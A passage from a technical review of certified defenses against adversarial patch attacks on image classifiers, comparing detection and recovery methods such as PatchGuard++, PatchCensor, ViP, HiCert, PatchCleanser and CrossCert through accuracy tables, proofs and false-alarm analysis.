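features along each axis. For example, with p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, w is 8. A 224 by 224 photograph then gives a grid of 24 by 24 features, and the patch can affect at most 8 by 8 of them, or one ninth. A mask of that size in the right place removes every feature the patch has touched. The remaining features are the same as for the clean image, so the masked prediction is too.

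PatchGuard++ also has a confidence threshold, τ. It raises an alert only if a masked prediction differs from the prediction for the full image and has a confidence above τ. This avoids some false alerts but makes images harder to certify. An image is certified only if every masked prediction is correct and has a confidence above τ. Otherwise, the prediction with the patch masked might be correct but have too little confidence to trigger an alert.

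With τ = 0.8, PatchGuard++ gave the correct label without an alert on 62.9% of clean ImageNet photographs, but certified only 28.0%. With τ = 0.5, the figures were 60.9% and 39.0%, and with τ = 0.3 they were 56.1% and 45.4%.

The main limitation was BagNet-33, whose small receptive fields can't relate parts of an object that are far apart. They are enough to tell a few very different objects apart, but not for finer distinctions. With τ = 0.6, clean accuracy was 96.1% and certified accuracy 91.8% on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On all 1,000 classes, they were 62.1% and 35.5% at the same threshold.

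### Searching only the most influential neurons

ScaleCert uses an ordinary ResNet-50 and searches fewer places for a patch. It relies on a clue similar to those the early detectors used: a patch produces a concentrated cluster of strong activations in a network's first layers. In about 75% of the patched images that Han and colleagues examined, the strongest activations formed a single cluster, whereas most clean images had several.

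An attacker could try to design a patch without this cluster. ScaleCert makes that harder by keeping only the strongest 10% to 20% of activations in an early layer and setting the rest to zero, so weak activations have no effect on the label. It then finds which pixels the remaining activations depend on and tries only the masks that overlap those pixels. To save more time, it merges masks that overlap heavily.

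This reduced the number of masks to between 25 and 64, and the time per photograph to between 219 and 508 milliseconds. The search itself may have contributed little to that reduction, because a fixed set with the same number of masks needs masks no wider than ScaleCert's. By the formulas in the last section, a fixed set of 25 masks needs a mask width of 70 pixels to cover every position of a 32 by 32 patch, while ScaleCert used 77 pixels. With 36 masks, both widths are 64 pixels, and with 64 masks, they are 56 and 58 pixels respectively.

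ScaleCert's guarantee is also in dispute. Han and colleagues present a proof that covers any patch within the size limit, whether or not it lies among the influential pixels. According to the proof, if a patch on a certified image produces a wrong label, at least one mask hides the patch completely and recovers the true label, which triggers an alert. But Zhou and colleagues classify the guarantee as not deterministic, because the ScaleCert paper itself shows that the pruning strategy can be broken.

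They may be referring to an adaptive attack in which Han and colleagues penalized strong activations. ScaleCert's detection rate fell to 82.1%, although the attack's success rate also fell, to 7.9%. That experiment tested the clue and doesn't by itself disprove the theorem. However, Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their detection algorithm may fail on rare examples that violate its assumptions. The choice of masks depends on activations that the attacker can influence, so more could go wrong than with a fixed set of masks. ScaleCert's certified accuracy is therefore less certain than the other figures in this section.

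### Dropping tokens from a vision transformer

A vision transformer doesn't need small receptive fields or pruning to keep a patch from affecting the result. It cuts the image into small squares called tokens, usually 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 photograph becomes 196 tokens. Each token starts as a list of numbers that depends only on its own pixels and its position. The tokens then exchange information through a series of layers. In each layer, token i receives a weighted average

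Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is the information from token j. The weights aᵢⱼ, known as attention, add up to 1. An additional token, which starts with no image content, gathers information in the same way, and the network reads the label from it.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) hides part of the image by setting the attention weights on that part's tokens to zero, so the other tokens receive nothing from them. If the weights are zero in every layer, the hidden pixels can't affect the label. Removing the tokens from the input would have the same effect.

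A convolutional network can't omit pixels in this way. It needs something in place of the hidden pixels, usually a gray or black square, which it could treat as part of the scene. A transformer can ignore the missing part and still combine information from the rest of the image, so PatchCensor can use an existing transformer without retraining it.

The masks have to follow the boundaries between tokens. A patch p pixels wide can touch at most ⌈p/16⌉ + 1 tokens along an axis, so a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 3. PatchCensor hides a 3 × 3 block of tokens and slides the block one token at a time, giving 12 × 12 = 144 masked predictions. Each mask is 48 pixels wide and hides 4.6% of the image. The same masks cover any smaller patch.

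Larger tokens reduce the amount of computation. With tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, a block of 2 by 2 is enough, and there are only 36 positions. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Huang and colleagues found that this version was much faster and certified a similar share of images.

*ViP* (2022) uses the same agreement rule with a masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer first trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The model has therefore been trained extensively on inputs with missing tokens.

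### Using fewer, larger masks

The simplest approach is to use any classifier with a coarse covering mask set, such as the 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels from the last section. But each of these masks hides 8.2% of the photograph, nearly twice as much as a PatchCensor mask.

Zhou and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per image with 36 masks, and cited 0.92 seconds for the original PatchCensor and ViP. Different hardware may have contributed to the gap, but PatchCensor also makes four times as many masked predictions. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 4 meters in 0.16 seconds and 25 meters in 0.92 seconds. Zhou and colleagues reduced the time to 0.02 seconds by using even fewer and larger masks, without a large loss in performance.

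### Reported accuracy on ImageNet

The table shows results against patches covering about 2% of the image. Adapted Minority Reports is Huang and colleagues' version of Minority Reports for large images. It uses the same number of mask positions as PatchCensor but a ResNet-50 as the classifier. Fine-tuning here means further training on images with random areas hidden.

| Detector | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Does a false alert count as an error in clean accuracy? |
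|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | BagNet-33 | 62.9% | 28.0% | Yes |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | BagNet-33 | 60.9% | 39.0% | Yes |
| ScaleCert | ResNet-50 | 58.5% | 55.4% | Yes |
| Adapted Minority Reports, fine-tuned | ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 56.3% | No |
| PatchCensor, not fine-tuned | Vision transformer | 81.8% | 67.2% | No |
| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | Vision transformer | 82.7% | 69.4% | No |
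| ViP | MAE | 83.7% | 74.6% | No |

The ViP figures come from a similar table by Zhou and colleagues. For PatchGuard++, they list 62.9% clean accuracy at every threshold, although the original figure falls as τ falls. They probably did this because their definition of clean accuracy ignores alerts. For PatchCensor, they combine 81.8% clean accuracy with 69.4% certified accuracy, as does the summary table in the PatchCensor paper. That paper's detailed results show that the clean accuracy comes from the network without fine-tuning and the certified accuracy from the fine-tuned one.

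PatchCensor's published tables had other problems. According to Zhou and colleagues, the main tables in the journal version used the same names for different metrics, which a later version corrected. For GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the summary still gives a certified accuracy of 83.7%, while the detailed results give 70.3%. Zhou and colleagues use the lower figure.

The newer detectors' clean accuracy would be lower if false alerts counted as errors. PatchCensor returns the correct label without an alert only when all its masked predictions are also correct, which is exactly when it certifies the image. Under the stricter definition, its clean accuracy would equal its certified accuracy, 69.4% instead of 82.7%. Adapted Minority Reports would have 56.3%, slightly less than ScaleCert's 58.5%.

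### How much of the progress came from better networks?

Certified accuracy rose from 39.0% with PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5 to 74.6% with ViP. Zhou and colleagues tested several alert rules on the same MAE network with the same 36 pixel masks to separate the effect of the rule from that of the network.

PatchGuard++'s rule with τ = 0.5 certified 61.4% of images on this network. Replacing BagNet-33 and its feature masks with MAE and pixel masks therefore added 22.4 points. Removing the confidence threshold added another 7.9 points, for 69.3%, but caused more false alerts. The last 5.3 points, up to ViP's 74.6%, must come from differences in the masks, the network or its training, because ViP's alert rule certifies exactly the same correctly labelled images as PatchGuard++'s rule without the threshold when the network and masks are the same.

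Smaller masks probably explain part of that last gain. Against patches of 16 by 16 pixels, Zhou and colleagues certified 68.9% of images using a vision transformer and pixel masks. PatchCensor certified 72.0% with a very similar transformer, even without fine-tuning. It hid 32 by 32 pixels at a time, while each mask in a set of 36 has to hide about 50 by 50.

"Better network" here doesn't mean only higher accuracy on complete images. Without fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 in Adapted Minority Reports was 80.6% accurate, only 1.2 points below PatchCensor's transformer. Yet its certified accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 67.2%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with the same masks and alert rule on three networks, again with 16 by 16 patches:

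| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Vision transformer | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 61.1% |

Clean accuracy varied by about 2 points and certified accuracy by more than 10. A network that stays accurate when parts of an image are missing can therefore certify many more images than another that is almost as accurate on complete images. Size alone doesn't seem to improve certified accuracy. Among three sizes of vision transformer that Huang and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, the smallest had the highest certified accuracy and was the fastest.

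A convolutional network can also learn to cope with missing parts of an image, at least when the images are simpler. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 25% of the image, fine-tuning raised the certified accuracy of Adapted Minority Reports from 18.5% to 65.6%, while PatchCensor's rose only from 48.5% to 55.9%. On ImageNet, fine-tuning barely changed the ResNet-50's certified accuracy against 2% patches, and PatchCensor's stayed higher at every patch size tested.

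## How many false alarms does the guarantee cost?

Certified accuracy can't rank detectors by itself, because it doesn't count alerts on clean images. A detector that raises an alert on every image would be useless, but every test image would have a valid certificate, because certified detection only requires an alert on every harmful patched version. With MAE, the network that Zhou and colleagues used for their main tests, this detector would have a certified accuracy of 82.5%. That is the network's clean accuracy, and it is higher than the certified accuracy of any detector in the last section.

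Papers that use the plain agreement rule often don't report false alerts, but readers can work them out. Under this rule, a correctly labelled image avoids an alert exactly when it has a certificate. Every correctly labelled image without one causes a false alert, so

false alert ratio = 1 − (certified accuracy / clean accuracy),

where clean accuracy ignores alerts. With MAE and 36 masks, Zhou and colleagues certified 69.3% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, which gives a false alert ratio of 16.0%. The same formula gives about 18% for PatchCensor without fine-tuning and 10.9% for ViP. For the German traffic signs in GTSRB, where certified accuracy was 74.3% and clean accuracy 97.5%, it gives 23.8%. Nearly one in four signs that the network reads correctly would trigger an alert with no attacker involved.

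### Two definitions of certified detection

Researchers also disagree about which patched images a certificate should cover. Minority Reports, PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert aim to detect all harm. If x′ is a patched version of a certified image, then

f(x′) ≠ y₀ implies an alert.

PatchCensor and ViP aim to detect every change of label:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) implies an alert.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly, f(x) equals y₀ and the two definitions are the same. They differ when that label is wrong. Suppose the classifier misreads an unpatched 50 sign as "80", and every masked prediction is also "80". The second definition allows the detector to certify this image, because any patch that changed the label would trigger an alert. But the label is wrong with or without a patch, and the detector raises no alert about the error.

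With the agreement rule, the detector mislabeled 6.6% of ImageNet images without raising an alert. Under the second definition, it would certify these as well as the 69.3% it labels correctly, so about 9% of its certificates would be for wrong labels. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so it is the same under both definitions.

Huang and colleagues defend the narrower guarantee. They argue that these errors come from the network's limits, that the attacker has no influence on them, and that developers can estimate how common they are before deployment. The second definition can also be checked without the true label. Zhou and colleagues reply that it assumes too weak an attacker, since a real one may know the true label and can exploit a mistake the network already makes. For someone who acts on the label, the first definition seems more useful, because a misread sign is equally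 dangerous whether or not an attacker caused the error. However, the agreement rule can almost never satisfy the first definition for images the network gets wrong.

Definitions also differ on whether a certified clean image must be free of alerts. PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert require this, which rules out a detector that always alerts. According to Zhou and colleagues, *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) does not require it. Without this requirement, a detector can certify more images by raising more alerts.

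### HiCert

HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, does this. It uses the same masks as the agreement rule but also checks the classifier's confidence in each masked prediction. It raises an alert unless every masked prediction matches the label for the full image and has a confidence of at least τ.

To certify a clean image, HiCert now allows wrong masked predictions, provided each has a confidence below τ.

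As in the proof for the agreement rule, some mask M covers the patch, which makes the masked patched image x′_M identical to the masked clean image x_M. The classifier therefore gives both the same label, and also the same confidence. Suppose x′ is harmful. There are two cases:

- If the label for x_M is correct, it differs from the wrong label for x′, and HiCert raises an alert.
- If the label for x_M is wrong, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ. This label may differ from the label for x′, which triggers an alert. If it is the same, the low confidence triggers one.

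In the speed limit sign example, an attacker could defeat the agreement rule because the classifier guessed "80" under the central mask. If the classifier was only 60% confident in that guess, the attacker can't raise that confidence, because the mask hides the patch. With τ = 0.8, HiCert therefore raises an alert even when the labels agree.

HiCert fails when the classifier is confidently wrong about a masked image. In one ImageNet photograph, a mask hid the dial of a combination lock, and the classifier labeled the image "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95. In another, a mask hid the flag on a flagpole next to a church, and the classifier returned "church" with a confidence of 0.96. Most wrong predictions on masked images were less confident. With τ = 0.8, HiCert certified 79.8% of the ImageNet images that had at least one wrong masked prediction.

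PatchGuard++ ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below its threshold, whereas HiCert treats low-confidence predictions as suspicious. This lets HiCert certify more images but causes more alerts.

### What HiCert gains and what it costs

The table compares the alert rules on ImageNet, using the same network, the same 36 masks and patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The last two columns give shares of all clean images, and the rest trigger an alert.

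| Alert rule | Certified accuracy | False alert ratio | Correct, no alert | Wrong, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 82.0% | 17.2% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 77.9% | 14.1% |
| Plain agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% | 6.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% | 3.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
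| Always alert | 82.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Certified accuracy and false alerts both rise from each row to the next. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that HiCert reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 points, compared with 9.1 for ViP. But alerting more often narrows this gap, and a detector that always alerts has none. HiCert reaches 0.1 only at τ = 0.9, where five out of six correctly labelled images trigger an alert.

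At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies 12.7 points more correctly labelled images than the agreement rule. These images already triggered an alert under that rule, but an attacker might have been able to remove it with a patch. With HiCert, the attacker can't produce a wrong label without an alert. To provide this guarantee, HiCert also raises alerts on another 26.9% of images, which the agreement rule labelled correctly, certified and accepted without an alert. The only change for these images is a new false alarm, so HiCert adds about two false alarms for each correctly labelled image it newly certifies.

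HiCert is more useful for images that the network gets wrong. With HiCert, 1.1% of all images were misclassified without an alert, compared with 6.6% under the agreement rule. HiCert certified about two thirds of the misclassified images. When it accepted a clean image, the label was correct 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the agreement rule.

HiCert's clean accuracy also depends heavily on how the measure is defined. Zhou and colleagues report 82.5% at every threshold, but if false alerts counted as errors, as they do in Minority Reports, it would be 42.4% at τ = 0.8. McCoyd and colleagues apply the same condition to certified accuracy, so HiCert's certified accuracy would also be 42.4%. The agreement rule has 69.3% on both measures.

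The stricter definition also has a weakness, because it doesn't count HiCert's alerts that an attacker can't suppress. If a clean photograph of a sign triggers an alert, the car can hand control to the driver. A sticker removes that protection if it makes the car accept the wrong label without an alert. A fair comparison therefore needs both certified accuracy and the share of images that are correct without an alert.

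Extending the guarantee to more kinds of patch makes false alerts even more common. When HiCert was tested on 5,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 1% of the area, its false alert ratio was 47.1% for a single square, 55.6% for a rectangle of any proportions and 61.2% for two squares. Certified accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.0% for a single square to 81.1% for a rectangle and 80.2% for two squares.

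### Attacks on images without a certificate

McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of the images they couldn't certify were secure in practice. If so, the plain agreement rule's lower certified accuracy would do little harm, and most of HiCert's extra alerts would be unnecessary.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with what they believe was the first real patch attack on certified detectors. They took 500 images from each of ImageNet, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each image, they optimized patches from 80 random starting points for 150 steps each, checking the detectors after every step. The defense success ratio is the share of images for which no harmful version of the patch got past the detector without an alert.

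The attack used the network's gradients but no knowledge of the detectors, so it wasn't adaptive. But it checked up to 12,000 versions of each image, which gave it many chances to get past a detector by luck.

This is the attack mentioned earlier. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, it defeated the agreement rule on almost all the uncertified images in ImageNet and more than a quarter of those in GTSRB. It also succeeded on almost all the uncertified images in CIFAR-100. In one comparison on ImageNet, the defense success ratio was 67.2% for the agreement rule and 94% for HiCert at τ = 0.8. HiCert's ratio was above 80% across all the datasets and patch sizes.

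On ImageNet, the agreement rule's certified accuracy is close to its actual robustness, and most of the uncertified images are vulnerable. A better proof could not certify many more of them under the same rule, because an image that has been successfully attacked can't be certified. Improving the result requires a different alert rule or a network that classifies masked images more accurately. On GTSRB, some of the uncertified images may be safe, but an adaptive attack would probably break more of them.

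The ImageNet result is less alarming than it first appears, because many of these attacks had little to do. Of all images in the full test set, 30.7% have no certificate under the agreement rule. They fall into these groups:

| Clean image | Share of all images | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, alert | 13.2% | Cause a wrong label and remove the alert |
| Wrong label, alert | 10.9% | Remove the alert and keep any wrong label |
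| Wrong label, no alert | 6.6% | Nothing |

The network already misclassifies more than half of the uncertified images. In the last group, a patch with no effect counts as a successful attack. Still, the attack could not succeed on almost all uncertified images without also succeeding on most of the first group, where it had to change a correct label to a wrong one and make all 36 masked predictions agree with the wrong label.

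HiCert's result depends less on how good the attack is. Against 32 by 32 patches, its certificates cover 93.8% of all ImageNet images, including those it mislabels, so even a perfect adaptive attack could succeed on at most 6.2% of them.

### When almost every image is clean

False alerts matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a system processes a million images, only one of which has a patch, and the network would label all the others correctly. With a false alert ratio of 16%, about 160,000 alerts are false and at most one is real. With HiCert's 48.6%, about 486,000 are false. Even a ratio of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alerts for at most one real one.

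An alert is much stronger evidence of a patch when attacks are common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have patches that trigger alerts. With a false alert ratio of 16%, the 900 clean images produce 144 false alerts, so about 41% of alerts are real. These detectors are therefore a poor way to find out whether a rarely attacked system is under attack.

An alert can still warn that the label is unreliable. On ImageNet, the agreement rule flagged 62.1% of the clean images the network misclassified, and HiCert at τ = 0.8 flagged 93.9%. Huang and colleagues compare this to selective prediction, in which a model withholds its answer when its confidence is low and passes the decision to a fallback.

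Zhou and colleagues argue that safety usually takes priority over usefulness in safety-critical systems. They point out that people tolerate maintenance interruptions at nuclear power plants and many false alerts from earthquake detection systems. Users who disagree can choose a lower τ. Changing τ has little effect on certificates or false alerts below 0.4, but false alerts rise sharply above 0.8.

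Their argument is convincing where the fallback adds little burden. At a checkpoint where staff would otherwise inspect everything, a detector that flags half the items saves half the work. The argument is much weaker for a car that hands control to the driver. If the car read one sign a minute, a false alert ratio of 16% would mean about ten needless handovers an hour, and 48.6% would mean about 29. The guarantee is only useful if somebody responds to the alert, and a driver who gets that many would probably stop taking them seriously.

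Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several photographs in quick succession, because HiCert often treats very similar images differently. If the system accepted a label whenever at least one photograph passed without an alert, it would raise fewer false alarms. But an attacker would then need to evade the detector only once, so the guarantee would hold only if the clean version of every photograph had a certificate.

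Certified detection also doesn't protect against attackers who only want to cause disruption by triggering false alarms. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with "unwavering certification", which guarantees that every patched version of an image receives the correct label without an alert. Its detector runs two certified recovery systems, returns the label from the first and uses the second to check it. The detector gave this guarantee for up to 44.68% of ImageNet images, but its certified accuracy for detection was 64.8%, lower than that of PatchCensor or ViP, and running two recovery systems made it much slower.

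## How much harder is it to guarantee the right answer than to guarantee an alert?

Certified recovery guarantees the correct label, not just an alert. *PatchCleanser*, the best-known recovery defense, was designed for this stronger goal because an attacker can force a detector to raise an alert on every image, and a fully self-driving car has no human to take over.

With 36 masks, certifying detection for an image takes 36 masked predictions, while certifying recovery takes 666. Fewer images can be certified for recovery than for detection. However, a recovery system has no false alarms, since it never raises alerts.

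### Bounds, votes and suspicious features

The first certified defense against patches, by Chiang and colleagues, used no masks. It relied on interval bound propagation, a method that tracks the range of values each number inside a network could take. For a given patch position, every pixel under the patch could be anything from 0 to 1, while the other pixels have known values. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, with midpoint c = (u + l)/2 and half-width r = (u − l)/2, and the layer computes Wz + b, then its outputs lie between

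Wc − |W|r + b and Wc + |W|r + b.

Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each label's final score. If the true label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no patch at that position can change the answer. The defender repeats the calculation for every position, 784 times for a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image.

The ranges are valid but often far too wide. Suppose two units in a network both copy the same pixel, whose value lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its ranges narrow, which was slow and reduced its accuracy. Training their largest network on all patch positions would have taken almost 15 days, so they trained it on a sample of positions. They thought the method was unlikely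 to scale to ImageNet.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, let the classifier see only a narrow vertical strip of the image at a time. Each strip votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 strips of width s, and the certificate assumes that the attacker controls all of those votes. Each one can take a vote from the leading label and give it to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. If n₁ is the number of votes for the leading label and n₂ the number for the runner-up, the leading label is safe when

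n₁ − n₂ > 2(m + s − 1).

An image 32 pixels wide has 32 strips if one starts at every column and strips wrap around the edge. If each strip is 4 pixels wide, a 5-pixel-wide patch can touch 8 of them, so the lead must be more than 16 to guarantee the answer. With 25 votes for "dog" and 7 for "cat", the lead is 18, and "dog" still wins 17 to 15 if the patch changes all 8 votes. With 23 votes to 9, the lead is 14, and a patch could make "cat" win 17 to 15.

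The method relies on the attacker's pixels all being in one place. Levine and Feizi's earlier defense, which shows the classifier a random selection of pixels, was designed for attackers who can change a limited number of pixels anywhere. On MNIST, that defense certified at most 8.0% of images against 25 altered pixels. When those 25 pixels had to form a 5 by 5 square, strip voting certified 52.8%. Strip voting's certificate is also exact, because there are few enough strips to try them all, whereas the older method had to estimate its result from random samples.

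On CIFAR-10, strip voting certified 57.8% of images with 83.9% clean accuracy, while interval bounds certified 30.3% with 47.8% clean accuracy. Strip voting did worse on ImageNet, because a narrow strip often isn't enough to tell 1,000 classes apart. Its clean accuracy was 43.1%, and it certified only 14.5% of images against patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

PatchGuard, which appeared the same year, removes suspicious features instead. Like PatchGuard++, it uses small receptive fields to confine a patch's influence to a window of the feature grid. Each feature supplies some evidence for each label, and PatchGuard sets any negative evidence to zero. In its simplest form, it scores each label by removing the window with the most evidence for that label and adding up what is left. The removed window holds at least as much evidence as the one the patch affects, so a wrong label can't end up with more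 evidence than the unpatched features supply. The true label loses its strongest window too, so certification requires checking that it would still score highest.

### Why the masked labels are not enough

A recovery system has to identify which masked prediction is correct, whereas a detector only has to check whether the predictions disagree. A majority vote doesn't help with recovery because the patch remains visible in most of the masked copies.

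The defender can't simply trust the minority label either. Suppose a photograph gets the label "cat" under eight of nine masks and "dog" under the ninth. The photograph could show a dog, with a patch that only the ninth mask hides, or a cat, with a patch somewhere else that the attacker designed to produce "dog" when the ninth mask is in place. The nine labels are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those labels can be right in both.

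To settle the question, PatchCleanser keeps the ninth mask in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. If the photograph shows a dog and the ninth mask hides the patch, all these copies are free of the patch, and the classifier should keep returning "dog". If the photograph shows a cat, one of the added masks hides the patch, and the label should change to "cat".

The full algorithm works as follows:

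1. Classify the image under each single mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask M that gave a different label, keep M in place and add every mask in the set, one at a time. If all these predictions match M's own label, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label.

### The proof

Write x_{M,N} for the image x with masks M and N both applied. The certificate requires the classifier to be right under every pair of masks:

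*If f(x_{M,N}) = y₀ for all M and N in a covering mask set, including M = N, then the algorithm returns y₀ for every patched version of x.*

Let x′ be a patched version of x, and let C be a mask that covers the patch. With C in place, x′ and x are identical, whatever other mask is added. The classifier therefore returns y₀ for x′ under C alone and under C combined with any other mask. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

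- If the algorithm stops at step 1, all the single-mask labels agree. The label under C is y₀, so the agreed label is y₀.
- To return a wrong label at step 2, some mask M would have to give that label and keep it under every added mask. But one of the added masks is C, which changes the label to y₀. M therefore fails the test.
- To return a wrong label at step 3, the most common label would have to be wrong. Then C, whose label is y₀, would be in the minority, and the algorithm would have tested it at step 2. C passes that test, so the algorithm would already have returned y₀.

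As with detection, the proof holds for any patch content, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense. The condition includes the case M = N, so the classifier must also be right under each single mask. Every image with a recovery certificate therefore also has a detection certificate, if both defenses use the same classifier and masks.

### What recovery costs

Checking the condition with 36 masks takes 36 single-mask predictions and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 predictions with two different masks. The total of 666 is 18.5 times the number needed for detection. The gap widens with more masks, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of masks. With 144 masks, recovery takes 10,440 predictions.

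The system doesn't need all of these at run time. If the single-mask labels agree, 36 predictions are enough, and each mask that disagrees with the majority can add as many as 35 more. At 16.7 milliseconds per prediction, the speed quoted earlier, a typical clean photograph takes about 0.6 seconds. The upper limit of 666 predictions takes about 11 seconds, in which a car at 60 miles an hour travels almost 300 meters. An attacker who can't change the answer might still delay it by causing many disagreements. *PatchCleanser* includes a variant that has the same guarantee and a running time that grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but its clean accuracy is lower.

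Two masks also hide more of the image than one. A pair from a set of 36 masks can hide up to 16.3% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, so the classifier is more likely to be wrong under at least one pair.

The table shows certified recovery on ImageNet against patches covering about 2% of the image. The figures for ViP, which uses voting for recovery, come from Zhou and colleagues, and the others from a comparison by Lyu and colleagues.

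| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ViP, recovery by voting | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

None of these systems raises alerts, so clean accuracy here is the share of unpatched images they label correctly. The vision transformer's clean accuracy was 84.8% without PatchCleanser, and the defense lowered it by less than one percentage point.

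Certified accuracy is lower for recovery than for detection, by an amount that depends on the method. ViP certifies 74.6% of ImageNet images for detection, 33 percentage points more than it certifies for recovery by voting. The gap was smaller with masking in the tests for CrossCert, where Zhou and colleagues used the same type of vision transformer for both tasks. They certified 66.2% of images for detection with PatchCensor and 57.8% for recovery with PatchCleanser. Part of that difference of about 8 points may be due to PatchCensor's smaller masks.

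### Can recovery be faster?

Like PatchGuard++, PatchCURE (2024), from the group behind PatchCleanser, saves time by masking features instead of pixels. Masking later in the network makes each masked prediction faster, but more of the network then needs small receptive fields, which reduce accuracy.

In the tests for MRCert, Zhou and colleagues measured 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy for a version of PatchCURE with a vision transformer, against 32 by 32 patches on ImageNet. These figures are 2.5 and 8.7 points lower than PatchCleanser's. The two results come from different experiments, so the differences are only a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost for the extra speed.

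CertMask is supposed to avoid the trade-off. Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against 2% patches, using only one round of masking. That would be 13.4 points better than PatchCleanser, with computation that grows in proportion to the number of masks. At least k masks cover each possible patch position, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the masked predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one.

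The proof in the CertMask paper doesn't support its claim that the voting rule returns the true label. The paper's four theorems concern only how many masks are needed to cover every position k times, and it is easy to construct a case in which the rule fails. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the true label. If the attacker makes all the other predictions wrong in the same way, the true label appears exactly six times and CertMask returns it. But if the attacker leaves one of the other predictions correct, the true label appears seven times. No label then appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the most common label, which is wrong.

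A real patch might not be able to control the predictions this precisely, but a certificate has to rule that out. Changing the voting rule wouldn't be enough, because the cat-and-dog example applies to any rule that uses only the labels from one round of masking. Lyu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which images to certify. If they checked only that every single-mask prediction was correct, the 75.5% would be a detection result, close to ViP's 74.6%.

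CertMask's claim about computation is also less impressive than it sounds. By its formula, covering each position of a 32 by 32 patch six times with 48 by 48 pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser, with its 36 larger masks, needs at most 666 predictions. Strip voting needs only one prediction per strip, so recovery in linear time is possible, but CertMask doesn't show that masking can achieve it with PatchCleanser's accuracy.

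### Recovery on traffic signs

With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify recovery for almost none of their traffic signs. With the smaller of their two networks, they certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in their test, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when a mask hides the digits.

The table shows the effect of their mask-aware training, described earlier, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. Clean accuracy is measured with PatchCleanser in place.

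| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small convolutional network | Mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Saxena and colleagues also attacked the signs with real patches. PatchCleanser slightly lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with ordinary training, from 76.6% to 74.6%. A network that often misreads masked signs gives PatchCleanser bad information. With mask-aware training, the defended network was right 85.7% of the time.

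That 85.7% is probably too optimistic, because the attacks targeted the undefended network. The 60.0% holds for any patch within the limit, but only for the 2,000 signs in the test. The team trained each network once, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

### CrossCert: a correct label without an alert

PatchCleanser gives no warning when it returns a label it can't guarantee. CrossCert returns the label from a modified PatchCleanser and raises an alert if a voting defense similar to Levine and Feizi's returns a different label.

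Suppose both defenses label the clean image correctly. What Zhou and colleagues can then guarantee depends on which of them has a recovery certificate for it:

- If both have one, neither label can change. The labels always agree, so every patched version gets the correct label without an alert. This is the unwavering certification mentioned in the last section.
- If only PatchCleanser has one, the returned label is always correct, but a patch may be able to trigger an alert by fooling the voting defense.
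- If only the voting defense has one, a patch may be able to fool PatchCleanser. The wrong label would then disagree with the vote and trigger an alert.

The last case reuses the agreement argument from the discussion of sensors, with a certified defense as the source that the attacker can't affect.

CrossCert can sometimes certify detection even if neither defense has a certificate. For each defense, it lists the combinations of patch position and wrong label that might succeed. If the two lists share no combination, no patch can make both defenses return the same wrong label. On ImageNet with 2% patches, this raised certified accuracy for detection from 61.1% to 63.2%.

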